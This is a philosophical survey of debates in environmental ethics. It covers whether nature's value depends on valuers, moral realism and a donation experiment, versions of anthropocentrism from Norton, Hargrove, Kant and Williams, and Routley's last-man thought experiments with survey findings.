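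Callicott has replied that moral feelings vary only within a normal range, much as height does. Following Darwin, he thinks natural selection favoured sympathy and other social feelings, because people who had them lived in larger and more peaceful groups. In his view, the resulting "consensus of feeling" can serve in place of an objective standard. However, as he recognises, most people may feel that only human beings matter. If the consensus is the final standard, environmentalists cannot say that it is mistaken.

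He therefore adds that culture shapes these feelings, and that people can criticise a culture by criticising its beliefs about the world. He says we oppose racism mainly by showing that the supposed facts behind it are false. In the same way, people who learn from ecology that they belong to a community of living things may extend their loyalty to it.

Benzoni argues that if evolved feelings are the final authority, nobody can criticise them, but if reason can correct them across cultures, then reason is the authority and Callicott has abandoned the idea that ethics rests on feeling. This argument seems too quick. Someone who is afraid of a rope because it looks like a snake will usually calm down on learning what it is. Reason has corrected the fear by correcting a belief, but the person was afraid only because they already feared snakes. Callicott can say the same about moral feelings.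 He cannot give this answer about someone who knows all the facts and remains indifferent, such as a rancher who knows everything about the pupfish and still does not care whether it exists.

Expressivists answer the worry about changing attitudes differently. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, following Blackburn, point out that "nature would have no value if nobody cared about it" is itself a moral claim. For an expressivist, accepting this claim means accepting a norm of valuing nature only as long as people in fact value it. Few people who love wild places accept such a norm. They want people to protect those places however attitudes change, so they can consistently say that an indifferent future public would be wrong to drain the pool. Some constructivists can say something similar, by judging imaginary situations according to the values people would reach from their actual standpoint.

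This reply answers the objection that nature would lose its value as soon as people lost interest in it. But Callicott cannot use it without changing his theory, which holds that a thing has value if and only if someone values it. The reply also doesn't show that people who lost interest would be making a mistake they could discover for themselves. They could use the same reasoning to say that we are wrong to care so much about a fish. Nature's value can settle that disagreement independently of what either side values only if it is objective.

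### Who counts as a valuer

It is also doubtful that only human beings value things. The biocentrist Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that human beings must do the valuing, even when they value plants and animals for reasons unrelated to human good. Rolston replied that lemurs cannot reflect on their values but show by their behaviour that they value their own lives. Callicott agrees that, after Darwin, we can easily believe this of other primates and mammals, and perhaps of all animals with backbones. He has called his theory "vertebragenic", meaning that any vertebrate can be a source of value.

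Benzoni asks what people should conclude from this. They surely do not have to value whatever other animals value, since a wolf may value a lamb only as food. If they should instead value lemurs because lemurs can value things, then a lemur's worth would rest on a fact about the lemur, and people would not be conferring it.

Callicott finds a similar line of thought in Kant. Each rational being regards its own existence as an end. When I realise that others regard their existence in the same way, I can no longer treat myself as the only end. Callicott thinks this gives a good working substitute for objective value, though not objective value itself. He adds that Kant had no good reason to include only beings who can return the respect, because human infants cannot do so. If valuing itself is enough for a being to qualify, many animals do.

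One can also hold that all animals that feel are valuers without holding that only they have value. Someone who traces all value to feeling creatures can still value a river. In *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, Jamieson opposes Callicott's early claim that animal liberation and environmentalism are incompatible, and argues that the theory of value implicit in animal liberation is consistent with strong environmental commitments.

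Benzoni goes much further. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, he proposes that the basic units of reality, down to electrons, are all subjects of experience, though most are not conscious. Value would then require a subject, as Callicott thinks, but not a human one. Rocks and oceans would only be collections of such subjects. Benzoni argues partly that nobody could ever verify the complete absence of experience, so it makes no sense to say that something exists without any. But this relies on a strict test of meaning that many philosophers reject, and people who doubt that a fish has final value are unlikely to find it easier to believe that an electron has experiences.

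Religious believers may hold that God is a valuer. In the book of Genesis, God looks at everything he has made and sees that it is very good, and in the book of Job he sends rain on a wilderness where nobody lives. If such places are good because God values them, their value depends on a valuer, but people cannot remove it by losing interest. If God sees that they are good because they already are, their goodness does not consist in his valuing them. Neither view settles which things have final value. Some Christians read the command to have dominion over the animals as placing human beings above the rest of creation, while others point to the covenant after the flood, which God makes with every living creature.

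### Does environmental ethics need moral realism?

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin ask whether environmentalists should at least hope that other people believe in objective value. They define *moral realism* as three claims: moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, some of them are true, and what makes them true does not depend on anyone's attitudes or agreements. Expressivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, while constructivists deny that moral truth is independent of attitudes. *Error theorists* accept that moral judgements are beliefs but think all of them are false. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin concede that error theory is probably unwelcome to environmentalists, and defend only expressivism and constructivism.

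Schwenkenbecher and Rubin's main argument builds on O'Neill's point that an environmental ethic needs only final value. If a forest matters for its own sake, people can have a duty to protect it that does not derive from any duty to one another. They also agree with O'Neill that Moorean intrinsic value does not require realism. Constructivists may have to give up objective value, but Schwenkenbecher and Rubin doubt that environmentalists would lose much. This is convincing as an account of what an environmental ethic must contain, but it offers little help against an opponent with different but equally consistent attitudes.

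A more practical worry is that people who doubt that morality is objective may not try as hard to live up to it. Protecting nature can require sacrifices, and people may find it easier to shirk a duty if they think it reflects only upbringing and evolution. Blackburn replies that whether to take such duties lightly is itself a moral question, and that an expressivist can answer no. But whether people would in fact take them lightly is a question for psychologists.

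### A donation experiment

In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) tested this near subway stations in greater Boston. Durwin, working as a street canvasser for a charity that helps poor children, stopped 138 people. He asked 46 of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". A control group of 47 heard neither question. All but one of the people he questioned said yes. He then described the charity and asked for a donation.

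People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups. The anti-realist question made no detectable difference compared with no question. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know the hypothesis.

They also ran a version online that asked people how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a neutral one. This was a weaker test because nobody had to give any money. The realist question did not make people more likely to say they would give something. After it, 80 percent said they would, compared with 90 percent in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher average came largely from people who said they would give the full $20.

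Schwenkenbecher and Rubin identify a flaw in the wording of the experiment's questions. The realist question is whether some things are right or wrong for all people, wherever they come from. An expressivist who condemns hitting children in every culture can answer yes, and so can many constructivists. The anti-realist question describes relativism, which is only one kind of anti-realism. The experiment therefore compared the thought that some moral standards apply to everyone with the thought that none do. It did not test whether people give more if they think those standards are independent of all attitudes.

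No independent replication of the experiment appears to have been published. Young and Durwin cite a similar earlier finding, that people cheat less after a reminder of morality such as the Ten Commandments. Verschuere (2018) reports 25 attempts to repeat that earlier experiment, with 5,786 participants in all. In the main analysis, people who had the chance to cheat claimed to have solved slightly *more* puzzles after a moral reminder than after a neutral one, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about the donation study, but it does not refute it, because the donation study used a different question and measured a different kind of behaviour. A single street experiment with fewer than 50 people in each group is still weak evidence that belief in objective value would help conservation.

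### Realism and agreement

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin also suggest that realism could hinder environmentalists. Many environmental philosophers want people to change their moral views, for example by accepting that an act can be wrong because of what it does in combination with millions of others. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found in their studies that people who regarded a moral belief as objective thought they were less likely to give it up. They were also less comfortable with people who disagreed and more likely to consider them immoral.

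As Schwenkenbecher and Rubin acknowledge, these are only correlations, and the questions did not single out realism exactly. More recent work suggests another explanation. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic than those who call morality objective, but as less morally serious. They propose that people call a moral question objective or relative partly to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. If so, stubbornness may lead people to talk like realists, and persuading them to give up realism might not make them more flexible. However, in one of the experiments, telling participants that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them had no effect on their answers, which counts against part of this proposal.

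A realist can also argue that belief in a right answer gives people a reason to keep looking for it together. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin reply that many anti-realists see cooperation as the sole purpose of moral discussion, and so have a stronger reason to seek agreement. But wanting agreement does not favour any particular outcome. Nevada's State Engineer and the Cappaerts agreed about the pumping near Devils Hole, and the pupfish kept its water because the federal government opposed them.

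## Anthropocentrism: what it claims and the arguments for it

Both sides in the Devils Hole case could have been anthropocentrists, since ranching and science both serve people. People who agree that human beings come first can still disagree about what to do with a spring. They may not even agree about what "coming first" means, because philosophers use the word "anthropocentrism" for at least four claims:

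- *Exclusivity*: only human beings and their states have final value.
- *Superiority*: human beings have far more final value than anything else.
- *Sufficiency*: human interests are enough to ground every duty that people have concerning nature.
- *Standpoint*: people make every value judgement from a human standpoint.

Exclusivity is anthropocentrism in the unqualified sense. The American lawyer William Baxter accepted it openly. The teaching notes *The Question of Moral Standing or Intrinsic Value and the Anthropocentric Answer* quote him as saying that he had no interest in preserving penguins for their own sake and that they matter because people enjoy watching them.

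Someone who accepts superiority but not exclusivity would give the penguins some weight of their own, though perhaps so little that human interests nearly always outweigh theirs. This is coherent because, as VanDeVeer (1995) argues in *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, things with final value need not have it equally. VanDeVeer also rejects the assumption that things with final value are always worth more than merely useful ones. A city's only reservoir might be worth more than a single beetle, even if only the beetle matters for its own sake.

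Sufficiency is about where duties come from. A person can think pupfish matter for their own sake and still accept sufficiency, if human interests happen to require the same protection. Exclusivity does not quite guarantee sufficiency, because the value of human beings might ground duties that serve no particular person's interests, such as a duty to keep the human species going.

Of the four claims, only the standpoint claim is hard to deny. Hayward argues that any ethic contains an unavoidable element of anthropocentrism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, agreed that answers to environmental questions must be human answers, resting on values that people can understand and live by, but denied that these answers must therefore favour only human beings.

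An example shows that he was right. A woman might judge that a pupfish matters for its own sake, that it matters as much as she does, and that she has duties to it that no human interest explains. She may be wrong, but she makes these judgements from a human standpoint like everyone else. She can therefore accept the standpoint claim and reject the other three. The Australian philosophers Richard and Val Routley compared the mistake to a familiar argument for egoism. I always act from my own motives, but it does not follow that I care only about myself, still less that only I matter.

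The label "weak anthropocentrism" adds to the confusion because authors use it for different views. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong anthropocentrism is exclusivity, and weak anthropocentrism is roughly superiority. The American philosopher Bryan Norton uses "weak" for a theory that still places all final value in human beings but takes a broader view of what is good for them. By the encyclopedia's definition, he is a strong anthropocentrist. Light (2012), in *Finding a Future for Environmental Ethics*, mentions that Norton has also called his view "broad", which describes it better. Eugene Hargrove, also an American philosopher, uses "weak" for a theory on which nature has final value but people still judge it from a human standpoint. His theory therefore allows that a songbird matters for its own sake, which Norton's rules out.

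Critics sometimes define anthropocentrism more harshly. Rolston, in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, quotes a definition on which humans are entitled to manipulate the world as they want, in their own interests. Even exclusivity does not imply this, since people who share a river have duties to one another about what they put into it.

### Norton's felt and considered preferences

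In *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984), Norton complains that philosophers on both sides had left the idea of a human interest vague. He distinguishes two kinds of preference. A *felt preference* is any desire or need that a specific experience could satisfy at least temporarily. A *considered preference* is one that a person would express after careful thought, including about whether it fits a world view they have rationally adopted. Such a world view includes scientific theories, a general picture of reality that makes sense of them, and moral and aesthetic ideals.

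Norton calls a theory of value strongly anthropocentric if it explains all value by the satisfaction of felt preferences, and weakly anthropocentric if it also gives weight to the ideals that shape considered preferences. He thinks economists often take the strong view because it lets them avoid value judgements. They can ask people what they want, perhaps adjust for how strongly they want it, and add up the results.

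Suppose an angler wants the state to stock a desert spring with bass, which would eat the pupfish living there. This is a felt preference, since a few good days of fishing would satisfy it. On the strong view, it counts as it stands. Officials would weigh it against the felt preferences of people who like pupfish, and would probably stock the bass because there are so few of those people.

On Norton's weak view, officials and the angler herself can also consider whether her wants fit her other beliefs. Suppose she accepts that humans evolved alongside other species and believes that people should live in harmony with the rest of nature. Destroying a population of fish for a few days' sport does not fit that ideal, so her considered preference would be to leave the spring alone. Norton admits that nobody ever fully reconciles their wants with a whole view of the world, so considered preferences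 are hypothetical. But one can still show a person that a particular want conflicts with something they have good reason to believe.

The spring may also change what she wants. After a few mornings watching the pupfish, she might lose interest in having bass there, much as someone with a free concert ticket might discover a liking for classical music. Norton values such experiences because they help people form better preferences, which makes nature "a teacher of human values" (quoted in Afeissa 2008, *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism*). Norton later called this *transformative value*. It seems to be instrumental, because the spring is a means to improving the angler's preferences, though Afeissa describes it as neither instrumental nor intrinsic. Unlike ordinary usefulness, it can't be measured by asking her in advance what the spring is worth to her, because she would answer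 from the preferences that the spring is going to change.

Tom Regan had already objected to theories like this one, arguing that an ideal of how to treat something makes no sense unless the thing itself has value. On his view, anyone who holds an ideal of harmony with nature implicitly assumes that nature has final value. Norton replies that a person can accept that there is a right way to treat a neighbour's horse simply because the neighbour cares about it. He adds that Hindus and Jains avoid killing insects mainly for the sake of their own spiritual development. This is a doubtful account of Jainism, which teaches that insects have souls and can suffer. Still, such a motive is possible, which is enough for Norton's argument.

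It is less clear that this motive can do everything Norton wants. If the angler asks why harmony with the pupfish would make her a better person, a natural answer is that she would be responding properly to something that matters. Norton has to answer instead in terms of human spiritual growth or the coherence of her world view. McShane argues in *Reply to Norton* that the problems she has raised for anthropocentrism affect the weak version as much as the strong one.

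### Hargrove's songbirds and museums

In an interview, *On Environmental Philosophy*, Hargrove (2014) calls his position "weak anthropocentric intrinsic value". Songbirds are useful to people when they eat insects, but people also like to hear them sing, and then they value the birds much as they value works of art. Hargrove considers this a human way of valuing the birds for their own sake. Callicott would call the same attitude non-anthropocentric, but the two hardly disagree about the songbird, since Hargrove's anthropocentrism is only the claim that people value things from a human standpoint.

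Hargrove objects to treating natural beauty as a tool for producing pleasure. If a waterfall is valuable because looking at it pleases visitors, its managers can conclude that more visitors will make it more valuable, even if the crowds gradually ruin it. Art museums, by contrast, take fragile paintings off display, sometimes permanently, without considering them any less aesthetically valuable. Hargrove concludes that beautiful things please people because they are beautiful, not the other way round. But a manager who counts the pleasure of future visitors also has a reason to limit the crowds, so the museum comparison is most persuasive when the object will never be displayed again.

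Epting (2024), in *Weak Anthropocentrism's Future*, thinks that teachers and researchers have neglected Hargrove's version and that it still applies to many current problems. Hargrove bases its authority on a tradition of appreciating nature, but Morito (1995), in *Value, Metaphysics, and Anthropocentrism*, points out that people also have traditions of admiring destruction. Paul Bunyan is a folk hero because he could level forests, and operators of earth-moving machines often describe flattening a grove of trees as an aesthetic experience. Hargrove compares judging nature to judging the *Mona Lisa*, where most people defer to experts. Morito replies that experts have authority only among people who already accept their tradition.

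The objection also applies to Norton, since an angler whose ideals are all about conquest could pass his test without giving up her love of bass. Norton would have to show that such a world view is irrational. But harmony with nature does not simply follow from the fact that human beings evolved, since species that evolved together also eat one another.

### The argument from simplicity

Norton's theory suggests a general argument for leaving final value in nature out of ethics:

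1. Human interests, broadly understood, already explain every duty concerning nature that people have good reason to accept.
2. The claim that non-human things have final value is a further assumption, and a hard one to establish.
3. People should not add an assumption that explains nothing more.
4. So people should not claim that non-human things have final value.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that people would have no reason to believe that anything other than human beings has final value. It does not prove that only human beings have it.

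The opening premise depends on how much the word "interests" covers. Vincelette (2025) rejects the premise, but *The Grounding of the Intrinsic Value of Nature* lists many interests it can include. People may need wild places for undiscovered medicines, knowledge of their own origins, beauty and peace of mind. American law has long relied on such reasons. Minteer notes in *Introduction to Nature in Common* that the National Environmental Policy Act refers to the health and welfare of human beings, including future generations of Americans.

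Light adds a practical argument. He thinks it is obvious that environmental problems are moral problems, and that philosophers make this harder to accept when they insist on a new theory of value. He points out that writers on animals and climate change have done better with older theories. But one of his examples is Peter Singer, who applies utilitarianism to animals and counts their suffering for its own sake. Light has a good case for using familiar theories, but not all of them are anthropocentric.

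The opening premise is hardest to defend when a species is of no use and costs a lot to save. Vincelette doubts that human interests could justify removing a dam that supplies a city in order to save a rare fish, or spending tens of millions of dollars to bring back wolves or condors if tourism never repays the cost. In *Moving beyond Anthropocentrism*, Katz and Oechsli (1993) argue that human interests cannot settle the dispute over preserving the Amazon rain forest.

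Norton's partial answer, according to Afeissa, is that people need not find a use for each species, because biological diversity as a whole is useful to them in ways that nobody can yet demonstrate. This argument applies to many species that seem useless, but it is weaker when someone has to choose between one fish species and a city's water, since losing that species might make almost no difference to the diversity on which people depend. An anthropocentrist can then say that there is no duty to save it. Vincelette thinks this conflicts with a common conviction that such a species ought to survive, but that objection will not persuade someone who does not share the conviction.

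Norton's test of his theory is also easy to pass. He asks whether it forbids what nearly all environmentally minded people already condemn, such as careless storage of toxic waste and the wanton destruction of other species. Wanton destruction is destruction without a good reason, so an ethic based on human interests can forbid it without giving up much that people want. The Cappaerts had a good reason to pump water, and the theories are most likely to conflict in cases like theirs.

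Vincelette also objects that many people protect living things because they think the loss would be bad in itself. This does not trouble Norton, who allows that talking *as if* nature had intrinsic value may help people correct their greedier preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more strategic position, *cynical anthropocentrism*, which holds that people have human-centred reasons to think in non-anthropocentric ways from day to day. For this to work, they may need to hide those reasons from others and even from themselves.

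Norton's own paper raises a different problem for the opening premise. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to leave a ruined planet to people living centuries from now. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, noticed that large policies affect who is born. If the present generation consumes recklessly, the people of the distant future will be different people from those who would have lived under a more careful policy. They cannot complain that the careful policy would have been better for them, because under it they would not have existed. So it is hard to explain the duty to conserve resources as a duty to protect particular people's interests.

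Norton's solution is to compare each generation to the manager of a family trust, who must keep the capital intact without knowing which descendants will benefit. He then considers a generation that chooses to be sterilised so that it can use up everything without harming anyone later. He thinks this would be wrong, because a universe with human consciousness is better than one without it.

This claim may well be true, but it weakens the argument from simplicity. It concerns the value of a state of affairs, apart from the interests of any particular person, and Norton says that science cannot prove the duty he bases on it. A biocentrist who thinks that a universe with living things is better than a lifeless one makes the same kind of claim. Norton's theory needs fewer such claims, but it still needs one. Denying that some things have intrinsic value can also make a theory more complicated.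 If a person's pain is bad in itself, someone who says that a dog's pain is not has to explain the difference.

### The argument from rational agency

Kant tried to explain it. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, presents his view as an attempt to justify the things people pursue. Most of these things are good only under some condition, as her mink coat is good only because people get cold. The argument then goes roughly like this:

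1. A thing that is good only under a condition is fully justified only if its goodness can be traced to something good without any condition.
2. When people choose an end for good reasons, they treat it as worth pursuing, and what makes it so is their rational choice.
3. So rational choice is good without condition, and any being capable of it is an end in itself.
4. Of the beings on Earth, only humans are capable of it.
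5. So only human beings are ends in themselves.

The search for something unconditionally good can end somewhere other than rational choice. On Korsgaard's reading, Aristotle made a similar search and ended with contemplation, the activity of understanding the highest things, such as God and the heavens. Kant therefore needs a separate argument that people's choices make their ends good. A Moorean would deny that they do, and say that people choose well when they choose things that are already good.

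Kant's conclusion also implies that people have duties *concerning* animals but none *to* them. This leads to his awkward account of cruelty to animals, which he considers wrong only because it hardens people towards one another. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he treats avoiding such cruelty as a duty to oneself. He even thinks people should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, though strictly speaking they owe this duty to themselves.

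The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked why cruelty to animals should make people crueler to each other if there is nothing wrong with it in itself. Someone who clearly distinguishes animals from people should be able to hurt animals without becoming more likely to hurt people. Kant could answer that animals show pain much as people do, so someone who learns to ignore a dog's cry will find it easier to ignore a child's. This is psychologically plausible, but most people think that the dog is the one who is wronged, which Kant's theory does not allow.

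### Korsgaard on animals as ends in themselves

Korsgaard later argued that a Kantian does not have to accept this. Her argument in *Fellow Creatures* begins with what people value when they treat themselves as ends. A person with a toothache wants it to stop, takes this to be a good reason to see a dentist, and expects others to take the pain seriously too. Only a rational being can ask whether a desire gives it a good reason to act, but a toothache is bad for people because they are animals that can suffer, not because they can reason.

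Korsgaard concludes that people who treat themselves as ends are committed not just to the value of rational choice, but to the wider principle that what is good or bad for a creature matters if such things can matter to that creature. They can matter to other animals, so other animals are also ends in themselves. Animals cannot take part in making moral laws, but the laws can still protect them, just as a parliament of adults can pass a law that protects babies.

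A more traditional Kantian could reply that the toothache matters only because a rational being has judged that it should stop, and that fish make no such judgments. But people do not seem to think of their own pain in this way. They would want nurses to treat their pain as important even if they were delirious with fever and could not judge anything. Korsgaard's account fits this better. It makes it seem arbitrary to care only about the pain of beings who can normally reason, though it does not show that people who do so contradict themselves.

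If she is right, Kant's argument leads to something close to sentientism, and gives a species no standing apart from its members.

### Human chauvinism

The Routleys' charge of human chauvinism is more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Routley thought that the dominant Western view rested, like other forms of class chauvinism, on blind loyalty to a privileged group. To answer him, an anthropocentrist needs to name a feature that justifies treating human beings so differently from everything else. The ability to reason fails because some human beings lack it, and the ability to suffer fails because many other animals have it. Membership in the human species applies to all human beings and nothing else, but on its face, it seems to name the privileged group without justifying the privilege.

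The problem about reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. If only beings that can reason have moral standing, then human beings who cannot reason have none.
2. Some human beings cannot reason, including newborn babies and people with the most severe brain injuries.
3. These human beings do have moral standing.
4. So some beings that cannot reason have moral standing.

The conclusion shows that an inability to reason is not enough to exclude dogs or fish from moral standing, though it does not show that they have it. Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases. The name is unfortunate, because the argument's point is that the people it concerns are not marginal.

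One reply is that a baby may already have the moral standing of a being that can reason, because it will probably learn to. This does not cover people whose injuries permanently prevent them from reasoning. Another reply is that moral standing depends on the *kind* of being someone is, and human beings are normally able to reason. An injured person has lost an ability that is a normal part of human life, whereas a dog that cannot reason has lost nothing. This difference is real and explains why the injury is a misfortune, but it does not explain why a being's own standing should depend on what others of its kind can do. If one chimpanzee learned to reason as well as an adult human, few people would deny it moral standing just because other chimpanzees could not.

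An anthropocentrist might instead say that human abilities are worth more than those of other species. Sterba (1994), in *Reconciling Anthropocentric and Nonanthropocentric Environmental Ethics*, finds no argument for this claim that doesn't already assume it. People rank reasoning above a cheetah's speed, but they are judging by what makes a human life go well.

Others think critics of anthropocentrism blame the wrong thing. Hayward says that the defects people attack as anthropocentrism typically do not involve a concern with human interests as such. One of Hargrove's students made a similar point by comparison with feminism. Feminists object to a male-centred view of the world, but they blame the trouble on patriarchy, the rule of men. The student suggested that the problem is likewise human domination, not the human point of view. This defends the standpoint claim well enough, but exclusivity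 still needs a reason for leaving out everything that is not human.

### Partiality to one's own kind

Williams thought it was a mistake to look for a feature that makes human beings superior. In *The "Human Prejudice"*, Williams defended what its critics call *speciesism*, the practice of giving someone preference just because they are human. When people hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, that fact alone moves them to help. They do not first ask how well the person can reason. The argument can be put like this:

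1. People may give special weight to those with whom they share certain ties, such as their children, without believing that these people are more valuable than others.
2. Being human together is a tie of this kind.
3. So people may give special weight to human beings, without believing that human beings are more valuable than other animals.

Lynch and Wells describe a case that supports anthropocentrism. If an animal attacks a person and you shoot the animal, most people would not expect you to feel remorse. They would be more likely to blame you if you shot the person, or stopped to work out which of the two mattered more. Lynch and Wells say that someone who stopped to do this would have had "one thought too many", a phrase they borrow from Williams.

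This argument avoids the problem about human beings who cannot reason, because they are still fellow human beings. But it seems to invite the charge of chauvinism, since a racist could also claim a special tie to members of his own race. Williams replied that the cases differ. "She's a human being" sounds like a reason to help someone, but "he's white" does not, which is why people who discriminate by race usually cite something else, such as intelligence or honesty. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) opens with a passage in which Williams expresses suspicion of philosophers who tell people they have no right to their thoughts.

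But whether something sounds like a reason depends on who is listening. In a society built on slavery, "he's one of us" may have sounded like an excellent reason, but it was a bad one. A better defence of Williams is that partiality is acceptable within limits. Parents may feed their own children before a stranger's, but may not steal the stranger's food to give their own a treat. Racism is wrong largely because it ignores such limits, whereas partiality to human beings could respect them.

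Sterba works out limits of this sort for other living things. He allows people to harm animals and plants in self-defence and to meet their basic needs, but not for luxuries. On this view, a town might be entitled to drinking water that a pupfish needs, but it would not be entitled to use that water for a golf course.

But partiality that respects such limits does not support exclusivity or superiority. Parents who put their own child first do not think that other children have no value, or less of it, and a stranger who puts another child first is not making a mistake. By the same reasoning, intelligent visitors from another planet could rightly put their own kind ahead of human beings. This would not have troubled Williams, who did not think the universe has a point of view from which human beings could matter more. Human beings matter to one another, and he thought that was enough to justify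 taking their side. It is enough when a person's life or livelihood is at stake, but it gives no reason to treat other things as having no value when no human being stands to gain or lose.

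## The last person on Earth as a test case

Almost anything people destroy matters to somebody, so it is hard to find a real case in which no human being stands to gain or lose. Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, therefore invented some. He presented them in 1973 at a philosophy congress in Bulgaria, in a short paper that Attfield (2008) reprints in *The Ethics of the Environment*. Routley opposed a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do whatever they like provided they do not harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. He called it "basic (human) chauvinism" because it puts human beings first and everything else far behind. He noted that the principle is less chauvinist if the "others" include every being that can feel than if they are all human.

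### Routley's four cases

In the *last man* case, one man has survived the collapse of the world system. He sets out to kill every animal and plant he can, and the killing can be assumed painless. There are no other people he could harm, so the principle permits what he does. Routley thought it was still wrong, and that people don't need unusual values to agree.

Routley's *last people* are meant to block the reply that the man is a vandal and that the principle just needs an added ban on wilfully destroying natural resources. They are numerous, and they know they are the last because radiation has made everyone infertile. They humanely kill every wild animal, eliminate the fish in the seas, farm all the arable land and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. They may do this for familiar reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs, seeking salvation or keeping everyone too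 busy to worry about extinction. Routley thinks they still behave badly. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, points out that this case sets real benefits to people against the loss of nature, so anyone who condemns these people must think the loss can outweigh the benefits. Callicott's 1979 retelling removes that comparison because his last people act out of bitterness.

The *great entrepreneur* is a last man who runs automated factories and farms. He makes cars from renewable and recyclable materials, sells them to a dummy buyer and scraps them soon afterwards. Output keeps rising, which pleases him, so by common economic standards he is doing well. Routley extends the example to a whole industrial society, which he says looks rather like ours. This case adds a criticism of economics, but it is less useful for deciding what has final value, since the entrepreneur's conduct may seem wrong only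 because it is futile to make cars that nobody will drive.

In the more realistic *vanishing species* case, whalers are hunting the blue whale to extinction for its oil and meat. The hunt may upset other people, but Routley says it does not harm or physically interfere with them, so the principle permits it. However, future people might want to see or study blue whales, so Norton or any other anthropocentrist with a broad view of human interests can condemn the hunt. The last man case is a better test because it has no future people whose interests could matter.

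### Moore's two worlds

Moore had used a similar thought experiment in *Principia Ethica*, seventy years before Routley. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought it irrational to aim at producing beauty in nature apart from any possible human contemplation of it. As Lamb recounts, Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds. One contains whatever they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets, all in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and he thought people should do what they could to produce it.

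Moore and Routley both remove human observers to see whether any value remains. Moore asks which of two worlds that differ in beauty is better, whereas Routley asks whether the last man acts wrongly when he destroys living things, whether they are beautiful or not.

Moore later changed his mind. Even in 1903 he thought that unseen beauty had negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. On that view, the beautiful world is not good at all if nothing in it has experiences. His change of mind does not prove that his first verdict was mistaken, but it shows that a careful philosopher can reach opposite conclusions about the same case. The later view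 is compatible with sentientism if the "somebody" can be an animal.

### From a wrong act to a valuable thing

Lamb argues that Routley's original argument was more modest than its reputation suggests. If the freedom principle is true, the last man is permitted to destroy every living thing. He is not permitted to do so, so the principle is false. This argument is valid, but it does not explain why the act is wrong. In 1973 Routley did not mention intrinsic value, and he denied that an environmental ethic has to give trees rights. He and Val Routley (later Val Plumwood) did not draw the conclusion about value until 1980, when they wrote that the last man destroys things of value.

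To get from the wrong act to that conclusion, one needs further premises. Peterson and Sandin (2013), in *The Last Man Argument Revisited*, supply them. Kaarlaakso (2025), in *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi*, a Finnish thesis on the debate, sets out their reconstruction, which goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong for the last man to destroy nature on purpose.
2. Nothing explains why it is wrong except that he destroys nature.
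3. If it is wrong to destroy a thing on purpose, and nothing else explains why, then the thing has non-instrumental value.
4. So something in nature has non-instrumental value.

Non-instrumental value here means much the same as final value. An anthropocentrist who agrees that the man acts wrongly has to reject either the second premise or the third. Rejecting the second means finding an explanation of the wrongness that depends only on human beings.

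### Do people think it is wrong?

The Australian philosopher Don Mannison, who called himself a human chauvinist "for the time being", asked what Routley could say to someone who did not share Routley's intuition. Mannison said a survey would not help, because it would show how people answer, not which answer is right. But a survey can show whether the intuition is common and what affects it.

Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 102 people online to imagine that the world has collapsed and only one man remains. Before leaving for another planet, he decides to destroy many things on Earth. Participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong). Half were things that earlier participants had judged valuable in their own right, such as an old-growth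 forest, a sea turtle and an original Picasso. Each had a counterpart valued mainly for its uses, such as a pine plantation, turtle meat or a print of a Picasso. Participants rated it more wrong to destroy the things valued in their own right, both on average (4.64 versus 3.06) and in each of the 11 pairs.

In 1974, Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, suggested that if humanity were certain to die out next Christmas Day, people who care about art would still regret the destruction of great works at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. In the Picasso case, participants thought it worse to destroy the original than the print, though they may not have thought it very wrong.

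In another study by the same team, a different group of 98 people rated the same 22 things without the story about the last man. The averages were 5.79 and 3.64. Comparing separate samples is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people think destruction is less wrong, though still wrong, when nobody remains to miss what is lost. The lists also mix forests with family heirlooms, so the averages do not measure attitudes to nature alone.

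Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings*, surveyed 1,508 people in Singapore in a larger experiment, using a scenario closer to Routley's. In their story, a war kills every human being but one and leaves other living things unharmed. The last human, who is about to die, sets a device to destroy all life on Earth in 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Half the participants read that people before the war had depended on nature for ecological services, and the other half read that people no longer depended on it. The two versions produced no detectable difference in moral judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the act was morally wrong was 5.37 in one group and 5.39 in the other.

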